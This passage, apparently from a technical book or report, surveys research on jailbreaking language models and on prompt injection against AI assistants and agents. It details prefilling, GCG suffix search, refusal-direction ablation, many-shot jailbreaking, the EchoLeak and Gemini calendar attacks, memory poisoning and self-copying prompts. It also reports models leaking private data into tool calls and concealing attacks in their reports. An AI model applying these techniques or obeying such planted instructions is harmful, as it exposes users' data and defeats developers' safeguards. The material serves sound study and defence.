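Both trained versions look safe when readers simply ask. But when an attacker supplies the opening of the answer (third column), the chatbot with shallow training names the murderer 90 per cent of the time, as often as before training.

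*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) presented evidence that real models had this weakness. Without safety training, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of 330 harmful requests, and Gemma to 85.4 per cent. When the researchers began each answer with a short apology and the start of a refusal, the rates fell to 2.1 and 1.0 per cent. Pre-training had already taught the models how a refusal normally continues, so safety training could achieve much of its effect just by making them more likely to start one.

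Qi and colleagues then compared the safety-trained models with the versions without safety training by feeding both the same harmful answers. The two versions' next-token probabilities differed most over the first few tokens and were much closer later. The researchers suggest this comes from the training data. People who write model answers have no natural reason to begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning scores answers the model itself produces, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening for the training to correct.

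Fine-tuning experiments support the same account. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised Llama 2's attack success rate from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent, and the model's probabilities changed most at the start of its answers. The researchers repeated the attack with a training rule that strongly discouraged changes to the first five tokens and weakly discouraged changes to later ones. The attack then succeeded 4.6 per cent of the time, compared with 88.9 per cent under ordinary fine-tuning.

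### Prefilled answers, sampling and output formats

The simplest way to exploit a shallow refusal is prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's answer for it. Anyone who runs an open model can do this, and some companies have let developers use it to control the format of replies. In Qi and colleagues' tests on Llama 2, attacks succeeded 42.1 per cent of the time with five prefilled tokens of a harmful answer and 57.0 per cent of the time with 40.

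An attacker who can't write the opening may be able to make it more likely. Many services let the caller set a temperature $\tau$, which changes the probability $p_i$ of each possible next token to

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature above 1 makes unlikely tokens more likely. Suppose the chatbot has only two possible first tokens, one that starts a refusal and has a probability of 99 per cent, and one that starts a helpful answer and has a probability of 1 per cent. At a temperature of $\tau = 2$, the odds of refusal fall from 99:1 to about 10:1, so the probability of the helpful token rises to about 9 per cent.

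The attacker can also try again. If the chatbot names the murderer in 0.9 per cent of independent attempts, the chance that it does so at least once in 100 attempts is $1 - 0.991^{100}$, or about 60 per cent. If deeper training lowers the rate to 0.1 per cent, the chance falls to about 10 per cent.

Average results over many attempts are hard to extrapolate because real requests differ in difficulty. If one request succeeds in 10 per cent of attempts and another in 0.1 per cent, the first will almost certainly have succeeded after 100 attempts, while the second will still have failed about 90 per cent of the time. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) made 10,000 random variations of each prompt and calculated how often a model would resist every variation in a smaller random sample. As the sample grew, the average across requests at first fell slowly, much like a power law, then exponentially once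 only the hardest request in the set remained. A developer who extrapolated from the early, slow part of the curve would therefore overestimate how well the model resists a very persistent attacker on that set.

Output formats can have a similar effect by leaving no room for a refusal. A model that must reply with a single letter can't begin with an apology, and one told to use only short words can't write its usual formal refusal. In Wei and colleagues' tests, the short-word rule worked on 22 per cent of requests with GPT-4 and 25 per cent with Claude v1.3. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that, on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, requiring one-letter answers still suppresses refusals in newer open models. A letter gives an attacker little practical help, but the finding matters for safety testing because a model may answer a multiple-choice question that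 it would refuse to answer in full.

### Training the model to refuse later

Qi and colleagues tried to make refusals deeper by training Llama 2 on examples that began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then changed abruptly to a refusal. The model would rarely produce such examples itself. The researchers used 256 harmful requests and mixed in ordinary ones to preserve the model's usefulness. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent.

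| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens prefilled | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| 40 tokens prefilled | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Changed sampling settings, first test set | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Changed sampling settings, second test set | 84.3 | 1.0 |
| Optimised suffix, first test set | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Optimised suffix, second test set | 65.6 | 19.0 |

Prefilling became much less effective even though the training set was small. The model's win rate on ordinary questions fell only slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent. But the prefilled attacks closely resembled the new training examples, so an opening in an unfamiliar style might have worked better.

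More recent training methods also affect later tokens of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged form of preference training with the standard method on three models, measuring how strongly each suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers. Total suppression over the first 128 tokens was about three times as large with the staged method. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0 on the paper's scale, compared with 3.3 for the standard method. The models trained with the staged method also resisted prefilling better.

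A model's hidden states can also show, partway through an answer, that the answer has become harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant message into the middle of an answer and examined the hidden states at those positions. They separated harmful answers from harmless ones much more clearly than the hidden states of the answer's own tokens did, and the separation grew as the answer got longer. A service could use this check to stop a harmful answer before it finishes, but only if the attacker doesn't control the software that runs the model.

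Avoiding a refusal at the first token is no longer enough to jailbreak every current open model. About half of Li, Wu and Liu's misspelled requests that avoided an opening refusal produced no harmful output. This suggests that later tokens now offer some protection, although some answers may have been harmless because the model misinterpreted the request.

### Searching for a suffix

Writing a jailbreak by hand takes time. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) automated the process in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They added a short string of tokens to the end of a harmful request and used a program to improve the string, which usually ended up looking like nonsense. The string only had to make the model begin its answer by agreeing to help. The method relied on the model to continue from that opening, so the program did not need to specify a complete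 harmful answer.

If $x$ is the request, $s$ the suffix and $y^*$ the desired opening, the program looks for the suffix that minimises the loss

$$L(s) = -\log P(y^* \mid x, s)$$

The opening also restates the request. If the program aimed only for a word of agreement, it could succeed with a suffix that changed the subject, such as one asking for a joke.

Testing every possible change to the suffix would take too long. With 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 640,000 ways to replace a single token. The program therefore uses the gradient, which estimates how the loss would change if a different token stood at each position. One round works as follows:

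1. Calculate the gradient at every position in the suffix.
2. List the replacements that should reduce the loss most at each position.
3. Pick a random batch of these replacements and run the model on each to find the actual loss.
4. Keep the best one and start again.

The third step is necessary because tokens are discrete. The gradient is accurate for tiny changes to a vector, but swapping one token for another is a large change, so a replacement that looks promising from the gradient can increase the loss. The method, called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), made Vicuna, an open model, produce 99 of 100 harmful behaviours. On another test, it produced the exact target text in 88 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent for the best earlier method.

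To make a suffix work more widely, the program can add up the losses for several requests and models. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on small open models, then tried them on closed models whose gradients they couldn't calculate. They reported success rates of up to 84 per cent on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66 per cent on Google's PaLM 2, but only 2.1 per cent on Claude. They suggest that the suffixes transferred well to OpenAI's models partly because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. Transfer therefore depends on more than the search method. The high figures are for models that are now several generations old.

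### A direction for refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues looked for refusal in the hidden states of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They averaged the hidden states separately for 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, then subtracted one average from the other. They repeated this at different layers and token positions and chose the difference that best controlled refusal. Scaled to length 1, this vector is the refusal direction $\hat{r}$.

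They removed it from a hidden state $h$ by subtracting the part of $h$ that lies along it:

$$h' = h - (\hat{r} \cdot h)\,\hat{r}$$

For example, let $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (2, 1)$. Their dot product is 2, so the new state is $(2, 1) - 2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6)$. Its dot product with $\hat{r}$ is zero, so it has no component along the refusal direction.

The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction at every layer and token made them refuse far fewer and produce unsafe answers. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

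Anyone with a model's weights can edit them to make the removal permanent, which cost less than $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model. On three tests of general ability, the largest edited model in each family scored within 1.5 percentage points of the original. A system prompt could still reduce compliance after the edit. The edited Llama 2 7B complied with 22.6 per cent of harmful requests with its default system prompt and 79.9 per cent without it.

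Users of a closed service can't carry out this attack, but the refusal direction also helps explain how prompts can suppress refusals. Arditi and colleagues ran Qwen 1.8B on 128 harmful requests, each followed by the same optimised suffix. At the last token of the prompt, the refusal direction became about as weak as it was for harmless requests, while a random suffix had little effect. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction shifted their attention from the harmful request to the suffix. Arditi and colleagues tested only one suffix on one small model.

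Later work has found more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated directions for 11 categories of refusal, including unsafe requests, tasks beyond the model's abilities and unclear questions. The directions differed, and removing one left other components of refusal in place. Yet steering along any of them produced the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. A single direction can therefore control refusal without containing everything that determines whether the network refuses.

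According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues also found in 2025 that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the hidden states still mark the request as harmful. The original method still works on somewhat newer open models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* extracted a refusal direction from Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B and checked that adding or removing it had the expected effect on both multiple-choice and open-ended questions.

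### How suffixes capture attention

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, used GCG to make 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, optimising each for one request. They then tested the suffixes on 741 harmful requests. Most worked on more than 2 per cent of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60 per cent.

The researchers focused on the template tokens between the user's text and the start of the answer. When they blocked these tokens from attending to the suffix at every layer, almost all of 1,000 previously successful jailbreaks failed. For most suffixes, the block defeated most attacks even when an agreeing opening was already supplied, so it did more than stop the model from beginning by agreeing to help.

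They also tested the reverse by copying the attention outputs at the template tokens from a successful attack into a failed attack on the same request. This restored the jailbreak in most of the 300 pairs tested. Blocking an agent's attention to planted text worked much less often in *IterInject*, but that study blocked it from only one token and in a limited range of layers. The difference may also reflect the longer chain of decisions in an agent's task.

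To measure the suffix's influence, Ben-Tov and colleagues used the fact that a layer's attention output is a sum of contributions from earlier tokens. If $Y$ is the total output at the last template token and $Y_S$ is the suffix's contribution, its share is

$$D_S = \frac{Y_S \cdot Y}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}$$

If the suffix contributes $(3, 1)$ and the request contributes $(1, -1)$, the total is $(4, 0)$. The suffix's share is $12/16$, or 75 per cent, and the request's is 25 per cent. In the real model, GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as other kinds of added text, including handwritten jailbreaks, and the harmful request contributed much less than usual. Suffixes with greater influence also tended to work on more requests, with a correlation of 0.55 at layer 20.

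This explains why Qi and colleagues' deeper training protected less against suffix attacks than against prefilling. A suffix makes an agreeing opening more likely and also weakens the influence of the harmful request on the tokens from which the model starts its answer, so there is less to trigger a later refusal.

Ben-Tov and colleagues used the finding to build a defence. During each run, they found the strongest 1 per cent of attention links from the user's text to the template tokens and reduced them to a tenth of their strength. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

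| Model | No defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.0 | 9.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 60.0 | 16.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0 | 23.7 |

The starting rates are identical because of how the researchers assembled the test set. Scores on two general tests fell by at most about 2 percentage points. But the suffixes were created before the defence, and an adaptive attacker could search for ones that spread their influence over more links.

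Attackers can use the same knowledge to strengthen an attack. Adding an attention term to the GCG loss raised the share of requests on which an average suffix worked from 11.2 to 20.9 per cent on Gemma and from 2.1 to 9.5 per cent on Llama. Suffix attacks therefore still worked on these open models from 2024, but the results do not show how well a suffix would transfer to the largest closed models of 2026.

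### Hundreds of examples in one prompt

Longer context windows made another attack practical. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues filled a prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answered harmful questions, then added a real harmful question at the end. Models can learn a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning, and here they learned to answer harmful questions.

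In the researchers' main tests on Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect, while 256 worked consistently. The examples didn't have to cover the same subject as the final question, as long as they were varied. When the final question was about deception, examples about discrimination alone failed, but examples from a mix of other harmful subjects worked about as well as examples about deception.

The results followed a power law. If $n$ is the number of examples,

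$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{harmful answer})] = C n^{-\alpha} + K$$

A smaller value on the left means a more likely harmful answer. $C$ reflects how strongly the model resists at the start, $\alpha$ reflects how quickly it learns from the examples, and $K$ is a limit that more examples can't overcome. The table uses invented values with $K = 0$ to show why the difference between $C$ and $\alpha$ matters. Its percentages are typical probabilities of a harmful answer.

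| Examples | $C = 8$, $\alpha = 0.5$ | $C = 16$, $\alpha = 0.5$ | $C = 8$, $\alpha = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | below 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 16 | 13.5% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 64 | 36.8% | 13.5% | 5.9% |
| 256 | 60.7% | 36.8% | 13.5% |
| 1,024 | 77.9% | 60.7% | 24.3% |

Doubling $C$ makes the model look much safer in a short test, but an attacker can reach the original success rate with four times as many examples. Halving $\alpha$ slows the attack more and more as the prompt grows.

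Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training mainly raised $C$. Training on many-shot attacks with harmless answers had the same effect and left $\alpha$ largely unchanged. A higher $C$ may be enough to protect a model with a short context window, but the largely unchanged $\alpha$ is a problem for a model with a very long one. They also found similar power laws in harmless tasks, which suggests that removing this kind of learning could damage a useful ability. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from the examples and were therefore easier to attack this way.

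Filtering out forged user and assistant labels wouldn't reliably prevent the attack either. Replacing them with "Question" and "Answer", translating them or swapping the two labels shifted the starting point of the curve but hardly changed its slope, and seemed to make the attack more effective. Placing a warning before and after the user's text cut the success rate of a 205-example attack from 61 to 2 per cent, while putting examples of refusals in front of the attack cut it only to 54 per cent. The researchers did not measure how the warning affected ordinary requests, nor did they test it against attacks designed to overcome it.

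*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same power-law relationship in Llama 3.1 8B, so the pattern was not limited to models from 2023. The attack may still fail on current commercial services, where providers can add warnings, limit prompt length or check prompts with a separate classifier.

### Refusals that follow reasoning

Some developers now train models to consider a safety policy in their working notes before they answer. The first word of the answer then depends on many earlier tokens. If $z$ stands for the notes, the probability of an answer becomes

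$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, z)$$

Suppose the publisher's chatbot concludes in 99 per cent of its notes that it must not name the murderer. It names him 0.1 per cent of the time after that conclusion and 90 per cent of the time after the opposite one. The overall rate is $0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.9$, or about 1 per cent. An attack that makes the chatbot reach the wrong conclusion in half its notes raises the rate to about 45 per cent. Reasoning can help the model recognise a disguised request, but an attacker can also target the reasoning itself.

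Ye and colleagues' results for OpenAI's reasoning models fit this picture. Standard jailbreaks rarely worked on these models, but forged reasoning often did. The resistance to standard jailbreaks can't be credited to reasoning alone, because OpenAI also changed the models and their safety training in other ways. A fairer test would try the same jailbreaks on the same model with reasoning turned on and off.

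Reasoning should also make a prefilled answer less useful to an attacker when the model reasons before it answers and a company controls the software. On an open model, the attacker can skip the reasoning or write its conclusion in advance, so a refusal that depends on the reasoning is only as secure as the software that runs the model.

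## From hijacked output to leaked data, harmful actions and stored instructions

An attacker who gets past a refusal, or never triggers one, has only made the model produce text. The stranger gains nothing if the office worker's assistant writes the client list on her screen, where only she can read it, but he gets the list if software emails the text to him. The damage depends on whether the application displays the model's output, loads images from it, runs the tool calls in it or saves it for later.

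### A deputy with the user's permissions

The application takes these steps with the worker's permissions. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) describes possible impacts ranging from theft of the user's data to unintended actions "using the user's credentials". The mail server and the file store have no record that a stranger prompted these steps. The mail server accepts the assistant's message because the worker's account may send mail, and the file store releases the client list because she is allowed to open it.

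This is the confused deputy problem that David C of the NCSC warned developers about. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, compares the model to a suid program. On Unix systems, a suid program runs with its owner's permissions no matter who starts it, so that ordinary users can do one restricted job, such as changing their own passwords. A mistake in the program can let them do much more. Here, the stranger's email is the ordinary user. Unlike a password program, which programmers can check line by line, an email assistant will attempt almost anything a sentence can describe.

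Ravia proposes the term "LLM scope violation" for cases where instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data without the user's consent. An outside email can reasonably supply facts for a summary, but it should not determine which internal documents the assistant quotes or where the quotation goes.

Willison (2025), commenting on Ravia's post, repeats his warning about a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. An attacker can steal data from an application that combines all three. An assistant that reads outside text and can delete files is open to sabotage even if it cannot send data out.

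### Data in the address of an image

Chat applications usually let models format their answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images. If an answer includes an image, the browser requests it from its web address as soon as the answer appears. That address can include extra text after the server's name, which the server normally logs in full.

This gives the stranger a way to get data out without an email tool. In his message, he tells the assistant to include an image from his server and to put the clients' names at the end of the image's address. When the worker's browser requests the image, the names are recorded in the stranger's server log. This works even if the image doesn't exist, though the worker then sees a broken picture.

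A link leaks data only if the user clicks it, as in Willison's ChatGPT demonstration. Rehberger's *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's mail, files and chats. A phishing email made Copilot find sensitive information in the victim's inbox and hide it in a link as invisible characters. Microsoft learned of the flaw in February 2024 and fixed it that July. Amazon dealt with a similar problem in its Q assistant for businesses by no longer displaying links. By June 2025, Willison had seen such attacks on a dozen products.

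### EchoLeak

Ravia's team at Aim Security found a way to steal data from Copilot without the user clicking anything. They named it EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711. The attack began with one email from outside the target's company and had to get past five obstacles.

| Stage | Obstacle | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | A classifier looks for injections | The instructions seemed to address the human recipient and never mentioned AI |
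| The user asks Copilot a question | Copilot retrieves only relevant text | The email covered many common office topics and repeated the instructions under each |
| Copilot writes its answer | A filter removes links and images with outside addresses | The answer gave the address separately from the link or image, a valid form of Markdown that the filter missed |
| The browser displays the answer | A security policy allows images only from listed sites | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch any address passed to it |
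| The user reads the answer | Copilot names its sources | The email told its recipient never to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons |

Attackers usually don't know what the victim will ask, and the second stage addresses this problem. Ravia's team first considered sending many versions of the same text with altered spelling, so that their embeddings would spread out and at least one would match each question. In a test on one of OpenAI's embedding models, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7. But the team didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, so they instead wrote one long email with headings such as staff onboarding and leave of absence. Copilot would probably split it into chunks, each close to a different kind of question. Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, though Ravia gives no success rate.

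The email contained instructions for the model to find the most sensitive information in its context window and add it to the image's address. The attack could therefore reach the conversation so far, documents Copilot had fetched for the current question, and details loaded in advance, such as the user's name, but it could not search all the company's data at will. A user's question about holiday rules would probably expose much less than one about a planned merger.

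The browser's security policy was the last technical barrier. Ravia's team looked through the permitted sites for one that would forward a request. They first found a SharePoint service that worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, but the Teams service had no such condition. A single unsafe entry can defeat a list of permitted sites, and entries can also go out of date. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) mention a later attack on Salesforce's Agentforce in which the list included an expired domain that anyone could buy for $5.

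The attack is accurately called "zero-click", but the victim still had to use Copilot. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explicitly assumes that the employee at least occasionally asks it to summarise mail or find information. According to the paper's chronology, Aim reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft completed a fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* gives the same months. Aim and Microsoft both made the flaw public on 11 June.

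Microsoft told Aim that the flaw had affected no customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also reports no known exploitation, and gives two severity scores, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of someone weaponising prompt injection to steal data from a production system. The product was real, but the only known attackers were researchers, and researchers had already used the 2024 flaw to take data from the same product with one click. Ravia's narrower claim is easier to defend: that this was the first such attack on a major AI application to need no specific action by the user.

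*CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, classifies the flaw as command injection. Microsoft's entry in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, updated in February 2026, classifies it as a failure to neutralise special elements in output that another component uses. The newer label fits the attack better because the data leaked only when other software acted on Copilot's answer.

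The reported fixes also concentrate on that step. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now removes embedded images and the kind of link previously overlooked from outside content. Microsoft's July 2025 post describes fixed rules that block known ways of sending data out, which Cyber Security News identifies as image injection and malicious links. Such rules can work even when the model obeys the email, but they cover known routes, and Microsoft had apparently overlooked the route through the Teams service.

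### Requests that never pass through the user's computer

EchoLeak relied on the victim's browser. ShadowLeak, another 2025 attack, targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that browses the web and can connect to a Gmail account. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, an email with visually hidden instructions told the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address that contained the data. The request came from OpenAI's servers, where the agent runs, so a browser policy could not block it and the victim's employer might find no trace of it on its own computers.

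Researchers reported ShadowLeak in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. There is no evidence of a campaign against real users, but this is less reassuring than it would be for an attack that leaves traces on the victim's computer, because only the provider may be able to detect this one.

An agent that can fetch web pages always has some risk of leaking data, since each request reveals an address to whoever receives it. Willison had admired the protections around Claude's web fetch tool, but in 2026 Ayush Paul found a hole in them.

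### Tool calls with altered arguments

In tool-call hijacking, the attacker influences which tool the model calls or what information it passes to the tool. Sometimes the attacker dictates the whole call. Willison reports that PromptArmor, a security company, demonstrated this on Google's coding tool Antigravity. A poisoned guide on a web page made the agent collect passwords and code from the user's project and send them out.

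The attacker can also alter a tool call that the user wants. Suppose the worker asks the assistant to forward some meeting notes to her manager, and instructions in the stranger's email cause it to add his address to the recipients. The worker did ask for an email, the assistant uses the right tool and the manager gets the notes, so the attack is visible only in the call's arguments, the details that the model fills in.

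Dong, Lu and colleagues tested a version of this in *The Claws in Plain Sight* (August 2026). They gave five models an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and asked for a tool call that would draft a neutral product offer. A memo from the attacker, also in the prompt, claimed that the review process required those details. The pressure rose over six levels, from empty fields and no memo to an order from a supposed compliance lead to fill in the fields even if another instruction said to leave them out.

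The researchers combined these six levels with four privacy policies, which made 24 sessions per model. They counted a leak if any of the four values appeared in the arguments. The table shows how many of the six sessions leaked data for each model and policy.

| Model | No stated rule | General rule to share little | Rule naming the four details | Same rule, placed above any memo | Total of 24 |
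|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| All models | 20 | 18 | 14 | 8 | 60 |

Models leaked details in half of the 120 sessions, and each leaking session revealed an average of 3.25 of the four details. The first column doesn't measure disobedience well, because the models in those sessions saw a form with empty fields and no rule against filling them in. Of the 90 sessions with a stated rule, 40 leaked. The strictest wording stopped leaks from both DeepSeek models but not from any of the Claude models, so a privacy instruction that works on one model may fail on another.

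Haiku's low total counts 10 of its 24 replies as sessions without a leak because the researchers could not extract any arguments from them. Among the 14 usable replies, 5 leaked, which raises the leak rate from 21 to 36 per cent.

More seriously, the paper does not break the leaks down by level of pressure, so it is unclear how many were due to the attacker's memo and how many to a form that asked for the details. The study also used one task and one session for each combination, and Dong and colleagues warn against ranking companies on the results. The customer data was synthetic, and the calls never left the test computer. The experiment shows that models write calls whose arguments break a stated privacy rule, but it does not measure how often a real application would send them.

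The researchers also checked for a less visible leak, in which a model uses a prohibited detail to choose another value. In 60 calls to the two DeepSeek models, they set the customer's income to $75,000, $175,000 or $275,000, and the offer stayed at the standard tier every time. When the policy allowed income to determine the tier, the models chose the right tier in all 30 calls, so the test could have detected an effect. If another model or task did produce this kind of leak, a monitor that searches arguments for exact copies of the prohibited detail would miss it.

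### Calendar invitations that open windows

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Google's Gemini assistants through calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. Gemini used separate agents for the calendar, mail, home appliances and the phone's apps, and a central model, the orchestrator, chose between them. As protections, Google prevented agents from starting one another and kept each agent's context private. But each agent sent its output back to the orchestrator, so when the calendar agent listed the day's events, any instruction in an event's title reached the orchestrator too.

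The attackers wrote event titles that imitated the end of the event list, much like a forged role marker, and told Gemini to wait for a word such as "thanks" before acting. The user asked about upcoming meetings and read the list. When the user thanked the assistant, the orchestrator called the agent the attackers wanted. Because this happened in a later turn, separate from the step that had read the invitation, it avoided the rule against one agent starting another.

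In this way, Nassi and colleagues opened the windows of a flat, switched on its boiler and lights, and deleted a calendar event. On Android phones, they could also start other apps, which let them stream video from a phone in a Zoom call and open a web page that recorded the user's approximate location. One attack used two invitations. The first had Gemini write a web address containing the titles of the day's meetings, and the second had it open that address, which sent six titles to the attacker's server.

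The researchers ran all the tests on their own accounts, and the paper gives no success rates. It counts 14 scenarios, but the one on stored disinformation comes from earlier work, and the paper describes a self-spreading worm without reporting a test of it. The user's settings determine whether a stranger's invitation appears in their calendar.

The researchers rated ten of the 14 outcomes as high risk or worse on their own scale. They considered nearly all of them "very likely", mainly because an attacker needs only a laptop, an email address and a victim who checks the calendar. These likelihood ratings reflect how easy the attack is to attempt, not how often it works. The researchers also estimated that combining five protections would reduce every risk to medium or below, but did not test them together.

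Google received the report in February 2025. Before the paper came out, it added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of suspicious links and a classifier for injected instructions. Its statement calls the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks. Google says it reran the original prompts and many variations to check the fixes, but gives no figures.

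### Leaked instructions and misleading reports

A leaked system prompt seldom hurts the user directly, but it can help an attacker plan. It may list the available tools and the rules the attacker has to get around. Brodt and colleagues describe injections that gather this information while they run. The planted text makes the model report which files, tools and storage it can reach, and the next action depends on the answer. A demonstration from August 2024 was the first in their survey to do this. Attackers who already know the product can skip this step, which may be why it is rare in the survey.

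The model's answer can also hide the attack. If the assistant sends the client list and then accurately reports five unread messages, including a question about an invoice, the worker has no reason to look further. EchoLeak's instruction not to mention the email had a similar purpose, and the only visible sign of that attack might have been a broken image.

The same model chooses the actions and reports on them, with the attacker's text in its context both times, so its report is not independent evidence. A log kept by the software that runs the tools would show what the application sent. Dong and colleagues searched the models' replies for signs of a conflict, such as mentions of a prohibition and an exception to it. The DeepSeek models leaked data in 26 sessions without ever writing anything like this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 discussed such exceptions in more than half of its sessions and still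 leaked data more often than any other model.

### Instructions that survive the conversation

An injection can outlast the conversation it arrived in if the application stores the text and loads it again. Otherwise, its effect should end with the conversation, because reading an email doesn't change the model's weights. Brodt and colleagues distinguish planted emails or documents, which return only when a search retrieves them, from entries in the assistant's long-term memory (facts such as the user's job or preferred language), which return in every conversation.

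The difference can be large even when the model rarely obeys. Suppose the worker has 50 separate conversations in a month, and the model follows a planted instruction in 2 per cent of the conversations that include it. If the instruction is in an email retrieved in a tenth of the conversations, it is included in five, and the probability that the model follows it at least once is $1 - 0.98^5$, or about 10 per cent. If it is in memory, it is included in all 50, and the probability is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64 per cent. Memory guarantees that the instruction is in the prompt, but the model may still ignore it, so the claim by Brodt and colleagues that memory guarantees reactivation is true only in the first sense.

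Planting such an entry is called memory poisoning. It works only if the outside text makes the model save the instruction and the model later obeys it. In SpAIware, a September 2024 attack on ChatGPT, a web page made the model save an instruction to its memory, and the model then kept sending data from later conversations to the attacker. Leaving the page or deleting the chat would not have stopped it, because the instruction remained in memory. Researchers later showed the same kind of attack on Windsurf, a coding assistant, starting from text in source code.

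An attacker can also save an instruction to fetch new instructions. In an October 2024 demonstration called ZombAI, ChatGPT's memory contained an instruction to keep checking a GitHub page for commands. The attacker could change the assistant's task by editing that page, without sending the victim anything more. Malware researchers call this kind of remote connection "command and control".

Ordinary files can store an attack too. Trail of Bits, the company behind the image-scaling attack, showed that text in a bug report could make GitHub Copilot add a backdoor to a program and that the change could pass human review. The backdoor then works without a language model because it is part of the software people install.

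Brodt and colleagues give no success rates for any of these attacks, so their descriptions show only that each route existed in a particular product at a particular time.

### Prompts that copy themselves

If the assistant can write to other people, a planted instruction can spread. Morris II, a March 2024 demonstration against email assistants, worked roughly as follows:

1. An email arrives that contains an instruction and an order to copy the whole text into new messages.
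2. The assistant stores the email in its searchable archive.
3. When the user wants to write a message, the search retrieves the email as background.
4. The model obeys and includes the text in what it writes.
5. The recipient's assistant stores the new message, and the process starts again.

The demonstration also made the assistants leak personal data and send spam. In October 2024, another experiment, Prompt Infection, passed an instruction from agent to agent inside a single system. AgentHopper, from 2025, moved between coding assistants through shared code repositories. Instructions can spread between agents through any place where one model writes and another reads, not just email.

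Whether such a prompt dies out or spreads depends on how many new mailboxes each infected one goes on to infect. A simple estimate multiplies the chances at each step:

$$R = n \cdot v \cdot r \cdot c$$

Here $n$ is the number of people an infected assistant writes to, $v$ is the share of them who use a vulnerable assistant, $r$ is the chance that their assistant later retrieves the message, and $c$ is the chance that the model then follows its instructions and copies the text accurately enough for it to work again. With invented values of $n = 20$, $v = 0.3$ and $r = 0.5$, a $c$ of 0.1 gives $R = 0.3$, and the prompt soon dies out after reaching an average of about 1.4 mailboxes, including the first. A $c$ of 0.4 gives $R = 1.2$, and the prompt can keep spreading until no vulnerable assistants are left to infect.

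Brodt and colleagues say that self-copying turns one successful injection into many. This happens only if $R$ is large enough, and they report none of the numbers needed to calculate it. The copying could stop if a model rewords the text or a person deletes a strange paragraph before sending it. A demonstration with a few willing accounts also doesn't establish $v$, which depends on how many people use the same product with the same weakness.

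### Promptware and the search for victims

Brodt and colleagues call prompts that behave like malware "promptware" and divide promptware attacks into seven stages. The attacker gets text into the prompt, overcomes the model's restrictions, explores the system, makes the instruction persist, sets up remote control, spreads to other systems and finally does harm. An attack can skip or combine stages. The practical argument for this scheme is that a defender who fails to keep the text out can still interrupt a later stage, for instance by stopping the model from writing to its memory.

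They applied the scheme to 36 published studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. The table shows how many stages the attacks used.

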